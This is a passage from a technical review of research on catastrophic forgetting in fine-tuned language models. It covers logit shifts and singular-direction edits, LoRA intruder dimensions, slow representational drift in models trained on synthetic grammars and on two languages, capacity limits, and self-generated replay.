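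Recovery is incomplete even with all three ingredients. The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the output matrix keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Freezing that matrix during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

### Subtracting the shift from a transformer

If the same shift causes the collapse in a transformer, subtracting it should restore the old facts. Palit and colleagues measured how much each old fact's logits had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged this change over the facts in A about the same attribute, such as birthplace, and subtracted the average from the logits. The subtraction removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the model with feedforward blocks, recall at its lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

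The subtraction can't have supplied the answers, because it was the same for every person. At most it could narrow the answers to one half, and guessing within that half would be right less than 2% of the time. The information about individual people must have come from the fine-tuned model. Calculating the average requires the old facts, though, so this method can diagnose the problem but can't repair it without old data.

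The shift was only part of the cause of the wrong answers. On its own, it produced a less severe collapse than the real one. It brought the model close to answering many old facts wrongly, and changes specific to each fact then made those answers wrong. Without the shift, those specific changes were too small to cause a collapse.

The researchers restored one group of weights at a time to its original values to find where the shift came from. In the attention-only model, restoring the weights that determine what attention heads copy removed 84% of the shift, compared with only 11% for the weights that determine which words the heads attend to. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed what the heads copied about each person, rather than which words they attended to.

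Preventing the shift doesn't prevent lasting loss. In the minimal model, Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training step, which stopped the collapse entirely. After 5,000 steps, however, recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. The fact-specific changes had continued to build up in both cases.

### Removing one direction from a language model's update

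In a large pretrained model, old facts come up in many kinds of prompt, so there is no single set of hidden states to average. Palit and colleagues instead edited the weights, using the singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along u_i. The v_i are at right angles to one another, and so are the u_i. The piece with the largest singular value is called the top singular direction. If training on each new fact changes the weights in the same way, that shared change should make up most of this piece early in training.

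The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, using 422 familiar facts, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they taught it either facts about 250 invented people or the manufacturers of real products it didn't know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one. At various points they subtracted the top singular direction from the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the transformer's blocks, tested the edited model, then resumed training from the unedited weights. The removed piece made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size.

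| New facts | Training step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

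The random control shows that not every change of this size helps. But it is a weak control, because a model's hidden states overlap little with a randomly chosen direction. A stricter control would shrink the whole update by about 8%, which would also remove 15% of its squared size.

Without any edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered after training on invented people but kept falling after training on real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this to whether the subject helps predict the answer. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so once the model favours the right group of answers, the shared direction can't help it further. The model then has to learn each fact separately, and the shift interferes with this. The type of a real product does give a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training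 never removes it.

The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. For instance, the model learned the products' manufacturers much faster. A cleaner test would use invented products throughout and vary only whether their names hint at the manufacturer.

### Does the edit merely rewind training?

Removing the top direction also lowered recall of the new facts, so the edit might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. To check, Palit and colleagues compared each edited model with the unedited model at the point in training when it had known equally many new facts. For real products, the results were:

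| New facts recalled by both models | Old facts, edited model | Old facts, earlier unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88% | 81% |
| 34% | 88% | 73% |
| 66% | 79% | 72% |

The edit therefore does more than return the model to an earlier point in training, but stopping training earlier would have achieved much of the same recovery. At step 400, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 55% to 79%. Stopping when the model knew 66% of the new facts would have given 72% recall of the old facts, or 17 of the 24 points gained by the edit. For invented people at step 80, the comparison isn't much use, because the model knew almost none of the new facts with or without the edit.

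In the minimal model, the recovery can't have come from the edit putting back something that the top direction had erased. At the lowest point, the removed piece responded almost entirely to μ, which is the same for every fact and so can't distinguish one fact from another. The evidence is less direct in OLMo, where the researchers didn't check whether the right answers kept their rank among the old ones. One direction per matrix seems too little to hold the answers to hundreds of questions, so the facts probably survived. But the update may have damaged a route that they all used, instead of only adding a pattern that competed with them.

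Palit and colleagues call their minimal model deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general. They also tested only one pretrained language model.

### Intruder dimensions in LoRA

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, applied the singular value decomposition to the fine-tuned weights, not to the update. They compared the strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong vector closely matched an original one, but after LoRA, some matched no original vector. The researchers call these intruder dimensions, defined as singular vectors whose cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

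The presence of intruders doesn't prove forgetting, because an intruder can lie within the space that the old vectors span. In 4,096 dimensions, an even blend of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. *VeFA* (2025) also argues that some rearrangements lower these cosines without any loss of knowledge.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix that had one. If W is the fine-tuned matrix and σuvᵀ is the intruder's piece of it, the edited matrix is

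W − (1 − λ)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting here means the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

This edit weakens the matrix's response to inputs along v and leaves its response to inputs at right angles to v unchanged. It can't restore an old piece that fine-tuning had cancelled, because it only shrinks something present in the fine-tuned weights. The improvement must therefore come from abilities that those weights still supported while the intruder interfered with them. As a control, the researchers weakened neighbouring singular vectors of similar strength that came from the original model, and forgetting got worse.

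Two-thirds of the forgetting remained, so the experiment doesn't show that all of it was overshadowing. Loss on general text also doesn't measure individual skills, so it's unclear which ones came back. This result was the most favourable of six LLaMA2-7B cases at that setting. With a rank of 16 on the same mathematics data, forgetting fell by 46.5%, but accuracy on the new task fell by 15%. In a model fine-tuned on code with a rank of 64, forgetting fell by 12.7% and accuracy on the new task by 5%. New structure that interferes with old abilities can also be part of what the model has learned for the new task.

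*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why LoRA produces intruders and full fine-tuning rarely does. A new direction stands out only if the update's strength along it exceeds a threshold set by the old matrix's singular values. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, which can cross that threshold. In the paper's experiments, full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, each far too weak to cross it. Full fine-tuning isn't always so diffuse, though. A single direction held about 15% of the squared size of the OLMo updates, perhaps partly because that experiment's training data contained repetitive sentences.

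To separate the effect of an update's size from that of its location, Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of a LoRA update for Mistral-7B. Applying it only to layers above the threshold raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 4.9 to 9,340, while an update of equal total size in the other layers raised it only to 39. The contrast was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about 1.5 to 1 in each.

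Halving the learning rate was simpler than limiting the update layer by layer and worked at least as well. For Mistral, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 without hurting performance on mathematics, while the layer-by-layer limit reduced the rise to 1.77. Some of the benefit of weakening intruders may therefore come from correcting an update that was stronger than the new task required.

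### Removing the weak directions instead

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) recovered most of the lost performance by keeping the strongest directions of the weight update and removing the rest. This should not have helped if the strongest directions always hid old skills. They fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each, then discarded every singular direction of the update that was too weak to distinguish from random noise. In one matrix, this left only 30 of 3,072 directions.

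Across the 30 cases in which fine-tuning had lowered a test score by at least three points, the edit recovered an average of 81% of the loss. In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions had cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93% to 1.1%. The edit reversed 88% of that drop. In *SLoRA*, Yang, Liao and colleagues found that removing the less important parts of a second task's LoRA update improved performance on the first task.

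These results don't prove that the weak directions were the cause. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which shrinks every direction equally, restored 76% of the losses in Abro and Tahir's comparison and did slightly better than their method on the GSM8K case. Their method did keep more of the gains that fine-tuning had brought on other tests, preserving 73% of them compared with 56% for averaging.

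The findings are compatible with those on OLMo if the same strong direction can both carry new learning and hide old facts, as the fall in new-fact recall suggests. How much it hides probably depends on the training data. Abro and Tahir trained their models to answer questions about reading passages, medicine and everyday reasoning, and this training may not push every old answer in one direction as training on lists of similar facts does.

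### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

In the best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025), models fine-tuned on programming or mathematics with LoRA learned considerably less than fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their performance on other tasks. If concentrated updates do more damage, we might expect LoRA to forget more than full fine-tuning, not less.

LoRA may forget less only because it learns less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it still forgot less than full fine-tuning when both reached the same accuracy on a new task, though this advantage disappeared at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no clear advantage even at a low learning rate. With each method, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the answers to 168 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It forgot the answers to 188 others after full fine-tuning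 and 176 after LoRA. On a medical test, where it learned nearly the same amount with each method, it forgot 264 after full fine-tuning and 286 after LoRA.

The choice of learning rate accounts for much of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning across many learning rates and stages of training. For every LoRA model they trained from GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B. When they compared the methods only at the learning rates best for the new task, LoRA again learned less and forgot less, as in the original study. Their conclusion applies to full fine-tuning with the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining, because switching optimisers made forgetting worse.

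Training on several tasks in sequence has also given conflicting results. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT forgot 19.9% on average with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower (59.5% versus 64.5%), so it must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a similar model, on six tasks in turn. Both methods did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then forgot more, especially at low ranks, and each task added new intruders. The researchers fitted a new output classifier before every test, so a misaligned classifier can't explain the difference.

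A higher rank may help by letting LoRA spread its update more widely. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), high-rank LoRA matched or slightly exceeded full training of Gemma-3-1B on questions about both older and newer events. But a high rank doesn't guarantee a widely spread update. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found that LoRA typically uses far fewer directions than its rank allows. When they trained on a mixture of subjects, a penalty that encouraged LoRA to use more directions lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text at every rank of 16 or above.

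All these comparisons measure how much performance a model loses, not whether the lost skills are still in its weights. A LoRA model could lose more performance than a fully fine-tuned one and still have less erased, if most of the loss came from a few strong directions in the weight update that researchers could remove. To test this, researchers would need to make the same edit to LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that had learned the new task equally well, then compare how much of the lost performance each model recovered.

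## Evidence from following fine-tuning for a long time

Most of the experiments so far tested a model at one or a few points during fine-tuning. If a skill disappears from the output early and from the hidden states much later, the conclusion depends on when researchers test the model. Jain and colleagues, for example, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities, but they fine-tuned their counting models for only 10,000 steps. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned similar small transformers for up to ten million steps and tracked both the models' output and their hidden states throughout. Palit and colleagues also saw individual facts erode slowly after an early collapse, but their models were learning new facts at the time, whereas Luo and colleagues gave theirs nothing new to learn.

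### A grammar with synonyms

The training text came from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of lower-level symbols, more rules replace each of those with another pair, and so on down to the tokens that the network reads. Every symbol has several rules, and the grammar chooses among them at random. Pairs that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. No pair can replace two different symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the symbols.

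A grammar with only two levels might have these rules:

- S becomes X Y or Y X.
- X becomes *a b* or *c d*.
- Y becomes *a c* or *d b*.

These rules produce eight sequences, including *a b a c* and *c d a c*, which both spell out X Y. If X never appears as *c d* in the fine-tuning data and Y never appears as *d b*, only *a b a c* and *a c a b* are left. The pair *c d* still means X, but it no longer appears in the data.

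In the main experiment, the grammar had four levels of rules, with 24 symbols at each level and six rules per symbol. It could produce about 11 trillion sequences of 16 tokens. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on these sequences for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol (m = 6 original rules, m_keep = 3 kept) and continued training on sequences from the remaining rules, which can produce about one in 33,000 of the original sequences. They didn't penalise the deleted rules or replay old data, and they left the learning rate at its pretraining value.

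### Three measures of forgetting

The researchers had the model generate 8,192 sequences, parsed them with the original grammar, and counted how often it had used a deleted rule at each level. Before fine-tuning, it used deleted rules about half the time.

To measure changes in the hidden states, they took a sequence x that used only kept rules and rewrote one of its symbols with a deleted synonym, giving x′. The correct prediction for the last token is the same for both versions, so a model that understands the synonym should have nearly the same hidden state when it makes this prediction. If ĥ(x) and ĥ(x′) are the two hidden states, with each of their d coordinates standardised, the similarity is

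q = average of ĥ(x)·ĥ(x′) / d

A value of q near 1 means the model treats the two synonyms alike. A model that ignored the symbol altogether would also give a value near 1, so the researchers swapped in a different symbol for comparison, which gave a lower reference value. If q falls to that reference value, the model is treating the deleted synonym like a different symbol.

The last measure is the model's loss on the final token, which rises as the correct token becomes less probable. The table illustrates the three kinds of test sequence with the two-level grammar and also gives the results of the real experiment.

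| Test sequences | Example (final token in bold) | Loss during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept rules throughout | *a b a* **c** | Falls smoothly towards the best possible value |
| Deleted rules throughout | *c d d* **b** | Rises early and keeps rising |
| Deleted rules only in the context | *c d a* **c** | Falls, stays near the best possible value, and rises much later |

In *c d a c*, the third token isn't enough to predict the fourth, because the kept versions of both X and Y begin with *a*. To predict *c*, the model has to identify *c d* as X and infer that Y comes next. After *d b a*, it should predict *b* instead. A low loss on such sequences shows that the model itself uses information about the deleted rules, which a linear probe can't show.

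### Fast suppression and slow loss

The deleted rules soon disappeared almost entirely from the model's own sequences, first at the lowest level and last at the root. Orders of magnitude more steps later, the hidden states for deleted and kept synonyms began to diverge, and at the same time the loss on sequences with deleted rules in the context began to rise. The model had therefore kept and used its knowledge of the deleted rules long after it stopped producing them, and then lost it. Luo and colleagues' linear probes showed the same pattern. The pattern also held for grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol.

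Prompting the model with the first half of a sequence from the original grammar didn't bring the old behaviour back. The model wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules. The second half usually fitted the first, even when the first contained deleted rules, so the model must still have been able to interpret those rules. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often didn't fit, but this happened almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

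These tests show that the models could still read the deleted rules, but they don't prove that the models could still write them, because the readout for writing could already have been damaged. Some evidence about writing comes from retraining models on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the rules used at a given level. Models retrained from points between the early suppression and the later loss relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. Models retrained from points after the loss had this advantage only at the root.

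The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while the hidden states still represented its deleted rules correctly. The fine-tuned model had to undo the suppression, whereas a new network learned these simple rules in very few steps. Relearning also slowed at every level before the representations deteriorated, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence of erasure unless one also checks the hidden states. The researchers ran this retraining test on only one of their four models.

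### How long suppression takes

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to suppress deleted rules at level ℓ was roughly proportional to m_keep^(ℓ/2). With three kept rules, suppression should take about five times as long at the root (level 4) as at level 1. Learning time in pretraining rose much more steeply with level, in proportion to m^(ℓ+1) for the upper levels. With six rules in pretraining and three kept in fine-tuning, the root should take 36 times as long as level 2 to learn, but only three times as long to suppress. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning can reuse the symbols that pretraining taught the model to recognise.

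To explain the formula, they consider a simplified model whose features already identify the symbols and stay fixed, so that only the readout learns. The first gradient step then changes each logit in proportion to the change in that token's correct probability. Take a token and its immediate neighbour. With six rules per symbol, about six tokens can follow a given one, each with a probability of 1/6. After the deletions, about three can follow, each with a probability of 1/3. The squares of these changes add up to

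1/m_keep − 1/m = 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6

At higher levels, the context affects the token only through a chain of ℓ rule choices, so about m_keep^ℓ routes connect the context to the token. Averaging over many random routes shrinks the differences between the tokens' probabilities in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of routes. The training signal is therefore proportional to 1/m_keep^(ℓ/2). If suppression time is inversely proportional to the signal, the formula follows.

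This is a simplification that assumes m_keep is much smaller than m. The full expression multiplies the signal by √(1 − (m_keep/m)^ℓ), which matters when half the rules remain:

| Level | Suppression time relative to level 1, simple formula | The same, full expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The measured curves for the four levels lined up when the researchers rescaled time by the simple formula, though their derivation supports the other column for this experiment.

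Luo and colleagues say that the derivation is justified only for level 1, so the formula describes suppression at higher levels without explaining it. At those levels, the right prediction depends on combinations of symbols that a linear readout can't capture, and the loss and its gradient have already changed by the time the levels begin to change. They checked this by training a linearised version of the transformer, which began to suppress level 1 at the same time as the real model but was slower at the higher levels.

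### Accumulated noise as the cause of the slow loss

Each training step uses a random batch of sequences, so each update combines a systematic change with random noise. Luo and colleagues propose that the systematic part suppresses the deleted rules and that accumulated noise later destroys their representations.

The time needed to move a weight a given distance should be proportional to 1/η for a persistent push and to 1/η² for accumulated noise, where η is the learning rate. This is because Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, the weight has moved by ηt if all the moves have the same sign, but typically by only η√t if the signs are random. With η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps with a persistent push and 10,000 with noise. Cutting η to a third raises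 these numbers to 300 and 90,000.

The results at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003 matched these predictions. The time until suppression was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the representations deteriorated was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate one-third as large, suppression therefore takes about three times as long and the loss of representations about nine times as long. Late in training, the distance between the current and original weights also grew in proportion to the square root of training time, as it would in a random walk.

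The representations might also have deteriorated because ordinary training keeps pushing down the probability of the deleted rules, even when the model almost never uses them. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which means it was at least about 3,000 times less probable than the top token. This removed the average push against tokens that the model had already suppressed but left the noise. The model's use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate instead of continuing to fall, but their representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so the continued push was not the cause.

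Noise can also move the weights steadily in one direction, rather than in a pure random walk. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) showed this for stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser than Adam. Once the optimiser has reached a set of equally good solutions, noise can move the weights through that set at a speed proportional to η². *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to Adam. Adam takes about 1/η steps to reach the good solutions, then moves among them for about 1/η² steps, towards those where small changes to the weights raise the loss least.

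A steady drift of this kind would also give the 1/η² law. The √t growth in distance suggests that most of the movement was random, but a small steady drift could still have caused much of the damage. Researchers could test for one by fine-tuning the same pretrained model many times on different random batches and averaging the final weights. The averaging would mostly cancel the random movements and leave any steady drift.

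The 1/η² law also doesn't hold for every network. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for slow changes in neural activity while performance stays stable, and the term also applies to artificial networks. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studied several simple networks without Adam. The rate of drift was proportional to η² if the noise acted directly along the set of equally good solutions, and to η³ if it did so only through small deviations from that set. In the second case, cutting the learning rate to a third would make the loss of an old skill take 27 times as long.

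An earlier analysis suggests why noise might damage the deleted rules and spare the kept ones. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) considers a linear network that computes WUx from an input x. Rotating the hidden states Ux and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves the output unchanged, so training doesn't resist such rotations, and random sampling of the data was enough to cause them. But the hidden states drifted more slowly for inputs that appeared more often. In the grammar experiment, training corrects any drift that harms predictions from the kept rules, but it can't do the same for the deleted rules because they never appear in the data.

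### Holding the weights near their original values

If drift causes the slow loss, preventing the drift should preserve the representations. Luo and colleagues tested this by moving each weight a small fraction, ηλ, of the way back to its original value at every step. With a large enough λ, linear probes could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly at the end of the run. A weaker pull only delayed the loss. Even under the strongest pull, the model suppressed the deleted rules as quickly as before, so suppression requires only a small change to the weights.

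Weight decay applies the same kind of pull towards zero, and therefore away from the original weights. It didn't affect the speed of suppression either, but it could destroy the representations after about 1/(ηλ) steps. That would be 100,000 steps with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, for example. Weight decay made little difference if noise would have destroyed the representations sooner.

A pull towards the original weights also only partly protected the output of larger models. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' average scores on four general tests by 9.6 and 9.0 points, respectively. With the pull, the scores fell by 5.4 and 6.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without it. This is consistent with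 small weight changes being able to suppress old behaviour, but we can't tell from the scores whether the remaining losses were suppression or erasure.

Prashant and colleagues also proved that when the learning rate η is small, the old loss rises at each step by an amount at most roughly proportional to η times the square root of the current loss on the new data. With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest early in fine-tuning, when the loss on the new data is usually greatest, which fits the early timing of suppression. But we can't infer from this limit how much forgetting occurs, and small increases over millions of later steps could still add up.

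### Models of two languages

To test whether the same pattern appears in natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly disappeared from its output well before step 100, but the model still used French context to predict English sentences. This corresponds to the test with deleted rules in the context.

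After about 100 steps, this ability began to decline. The hidden states for normal French sentences also became more similar to those for the same sentences with their words shuffled, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to process French sentence structure. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the French context with unrelated French sentences. Before the decline, relevant French context had improved predictions about as much as relevant English context did. By the end of fine-tuning, it barely helped, much as in a model that had never learned French.

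Retraining on both languages confirmed the change. A model from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Models from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, nearly as long as one pretrained only on English. The comparison with the English-only model matters because even that model learned French faster than a network with random weights.

The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they paired English with Turkish, whose grammar is much less like that of English. They also repeated the English-French experiment without weight decay and found the same sequence.

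Even the slow loss was fairly fast in these models, since a hundred steps of fine-tuning used only about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% as many as pretraining. There is also less reason to attribute the loss to noise, because Luo and colleagues didn't report how its timing depended on the learning rate for these models, which were still getting better at the language they kept. Learning more English could have systematically changed features that French needed. Repeating the learning-rate test with the bilingual models would help distinguish this effect from noise.

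### Restricting the style of code models

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 835,104 Python files and converted either their indentation or their string formatting to a single style, without changing what the programs did. In the indentation experiment, every file used four spaces per level instead of alternatives such as tabs or two spaces. The researchers trained for 30,000 steps and used the same kinds of measures as in the bilingual experiments.

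They found a similar separation between the two timescales only in limited cases, which is weak support for their statement that the separation is "a general phenomenon in fine-tuning with natural language". The code experiments may have been too short to show the later loss, since their learning rate was less than a third of the main one in the grammar experiments. But the models differ so much in size and training that we can't use the grammar results to work out how many steps would be enough.

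### Fine-tuning on wholly new rules

All of these experiments fine-tuned the model only on part of what it already knew. In the grammar, the kept rules used the same symbols as the deleted ones, so fine-tuning kept using much of the machinery for recognising those symbols. This may have helped the old representations last. Most fine-tuning also teaches something new, which can conflict with old knowledge or compete with it for space in the weights.

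Luo and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by replacing all the rules at only one level of the grammar with new random ones. The model soon lost the ability to use the changed level. It could still predict tokens from the three levels below after a change at the root, but after a change at the lowest level its predictions were at first little better than random guesses. It then learned the new grammar one level at a time, which took much longer than the initial adjustment.

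A change at a lower level meant more relearning, because the model also had to relearn the levels above, even though their rules hadn't changed. Its hidden states had stopped distinguishing the symbols those rules depend on, which looks more disruptive than the effect of deleting rules. This doesn't establish that the old knowledge was gone, because the researchers measured the hidden states only on sequences from the new grammar, in which the same pair of tokens could stand for a different symbol. To find out whether the new rules had erased the old ones or only replaced them in the output, they would need to test the model on sequences from the old grammar, and retrain it on some of the old rules while leaving others out.

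## Evidence from models with little room left

The strongest reason to expect real overwriting is limited capacity. A full network can store something new only by losing something old, and no prompt or added vector can recover information that the weights no longer store.

### How much a network can hold

Researchers measure capacity in bits per parameter, where a parameter is any number that training adjusts, nearly always a weight in a transformer. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on invented biographies like those Zheng and colleagues later used. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the attributes at random, so they knew how much information the facts contained. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birthdays takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

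They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens. Nothing in such a sequence helps to predict the rest, so a model that does better than chance must have stored part of it. If there are 1,024 equally likely tokens, each one carries 10 bits. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 is missing 2 bits, so it has stored the other 8. As the researchers added more data, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 to 27 million bits.

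### Two models learn Spanish

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Martin Marek and colleagues at New York University applied this idea to fine-tuning. Many of their experiments used a transformer with 6 million parameters, which can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. When they trained a small model on various mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, no mixture gave a low loss on both languages.

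They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The other had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens in all. To protect the old abilities, the researchers minimised

loss on Spanish + λ × average of Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token, and the average is over text that the original model generated. The second term, called the KL divergence, is zero if the predictions haven't changed. A larger λ keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions closer to the original's.

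The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at one language only by losing some of the other, and λ determined how much of each it kept.

However, neither model could have stored its whole training text. At even one unpredictable bit per token, the first model's text would have contained 120 million bits, five times the upper estimate of the model's capacity. The difference must come from how fully training had used the weights, which the number of tokens per parameter measures only indirectly. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the stored information itself.

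The researchers found the same pattern in wider comparisons. They varied the length of pretraining for the 6-million-parameter model, and separately compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. They fine-tuned each model until it reached a target loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small or long-trained models never reached the target.

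### Replay of the model's own text

Replay usually requires old training data, which developers may not have. Marek and colleagues avoided this by freezing a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sampling text from it. In a simple demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned in turn to add three-digit numbers, reverse them, sort their digits and add them modulo 1,000. Without replay, learning each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, but it forgot nothing when training included self-generated examples of those tasks.

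The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. When given only a start-of-text marker, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as medical abstracts and Python code. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on these passages almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Passages from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with this penalty. But training Llama to predict those passages in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because it had to learn another kind of text.

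Across models of many sizes, replay reduced forgetting far more than extra parameters did. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports less forgetting with replay, and when the new data was introduced earlier during pretraining.

### What the trade-off establishes

The long-trained model's failure is better evidence of overwriting than an ordinary fall in scores. If fine-tuning had only hidden the model's English, the penalty should have restored it, because the penalty rewards the old predictions and the two languages are easy to tell apart. The model still couldn't handle both languages, which suggests that its weights had no room for both.

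But a limit on joint performance doesn't show that fine-tuning erased any particular fact or feature. The model may have lost some of its English knowledge completely or kept all of it less precisely. Without the penalty, it may also have suppressed English long before overwriting it, as Luo and colleagues' bilingual models did. And because training was capped at 100 passes, we can't tell whether the model had no room or learned slowly.

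Facts with a known information content would allow a cleaner test. At 2 bits per parameter, a full model with 6 million parameters would hold the attributes of about 260,000 invented people. To learn 20,000 more, it would have to lose roughly as many bits as it gained. Researchers could then retrain it on some of the original people and measure how many of the others it could recall again.

The success of replay is weaker evidence about which hypothesis is right. It shows that forgetting was avoidable, but replay, like holding function vectors in place, would work whether fine-tuning erases old skills or hides them, so we can't use it to determine what an unprotected model has lost.

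### Why long pretraining makes models fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of a released model, OLMo-1B, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They call this effect of long pretraining "catastrophic overtraining". It didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, as one would expect if the smaller model had less spare capacity.

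Another of their experiments suggests a different cause. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Noise blurs the weights, as in Hinton and Plaut's analysis of damaged memories, without adding knowledge that needs space or a pattern that could hide an old skill.

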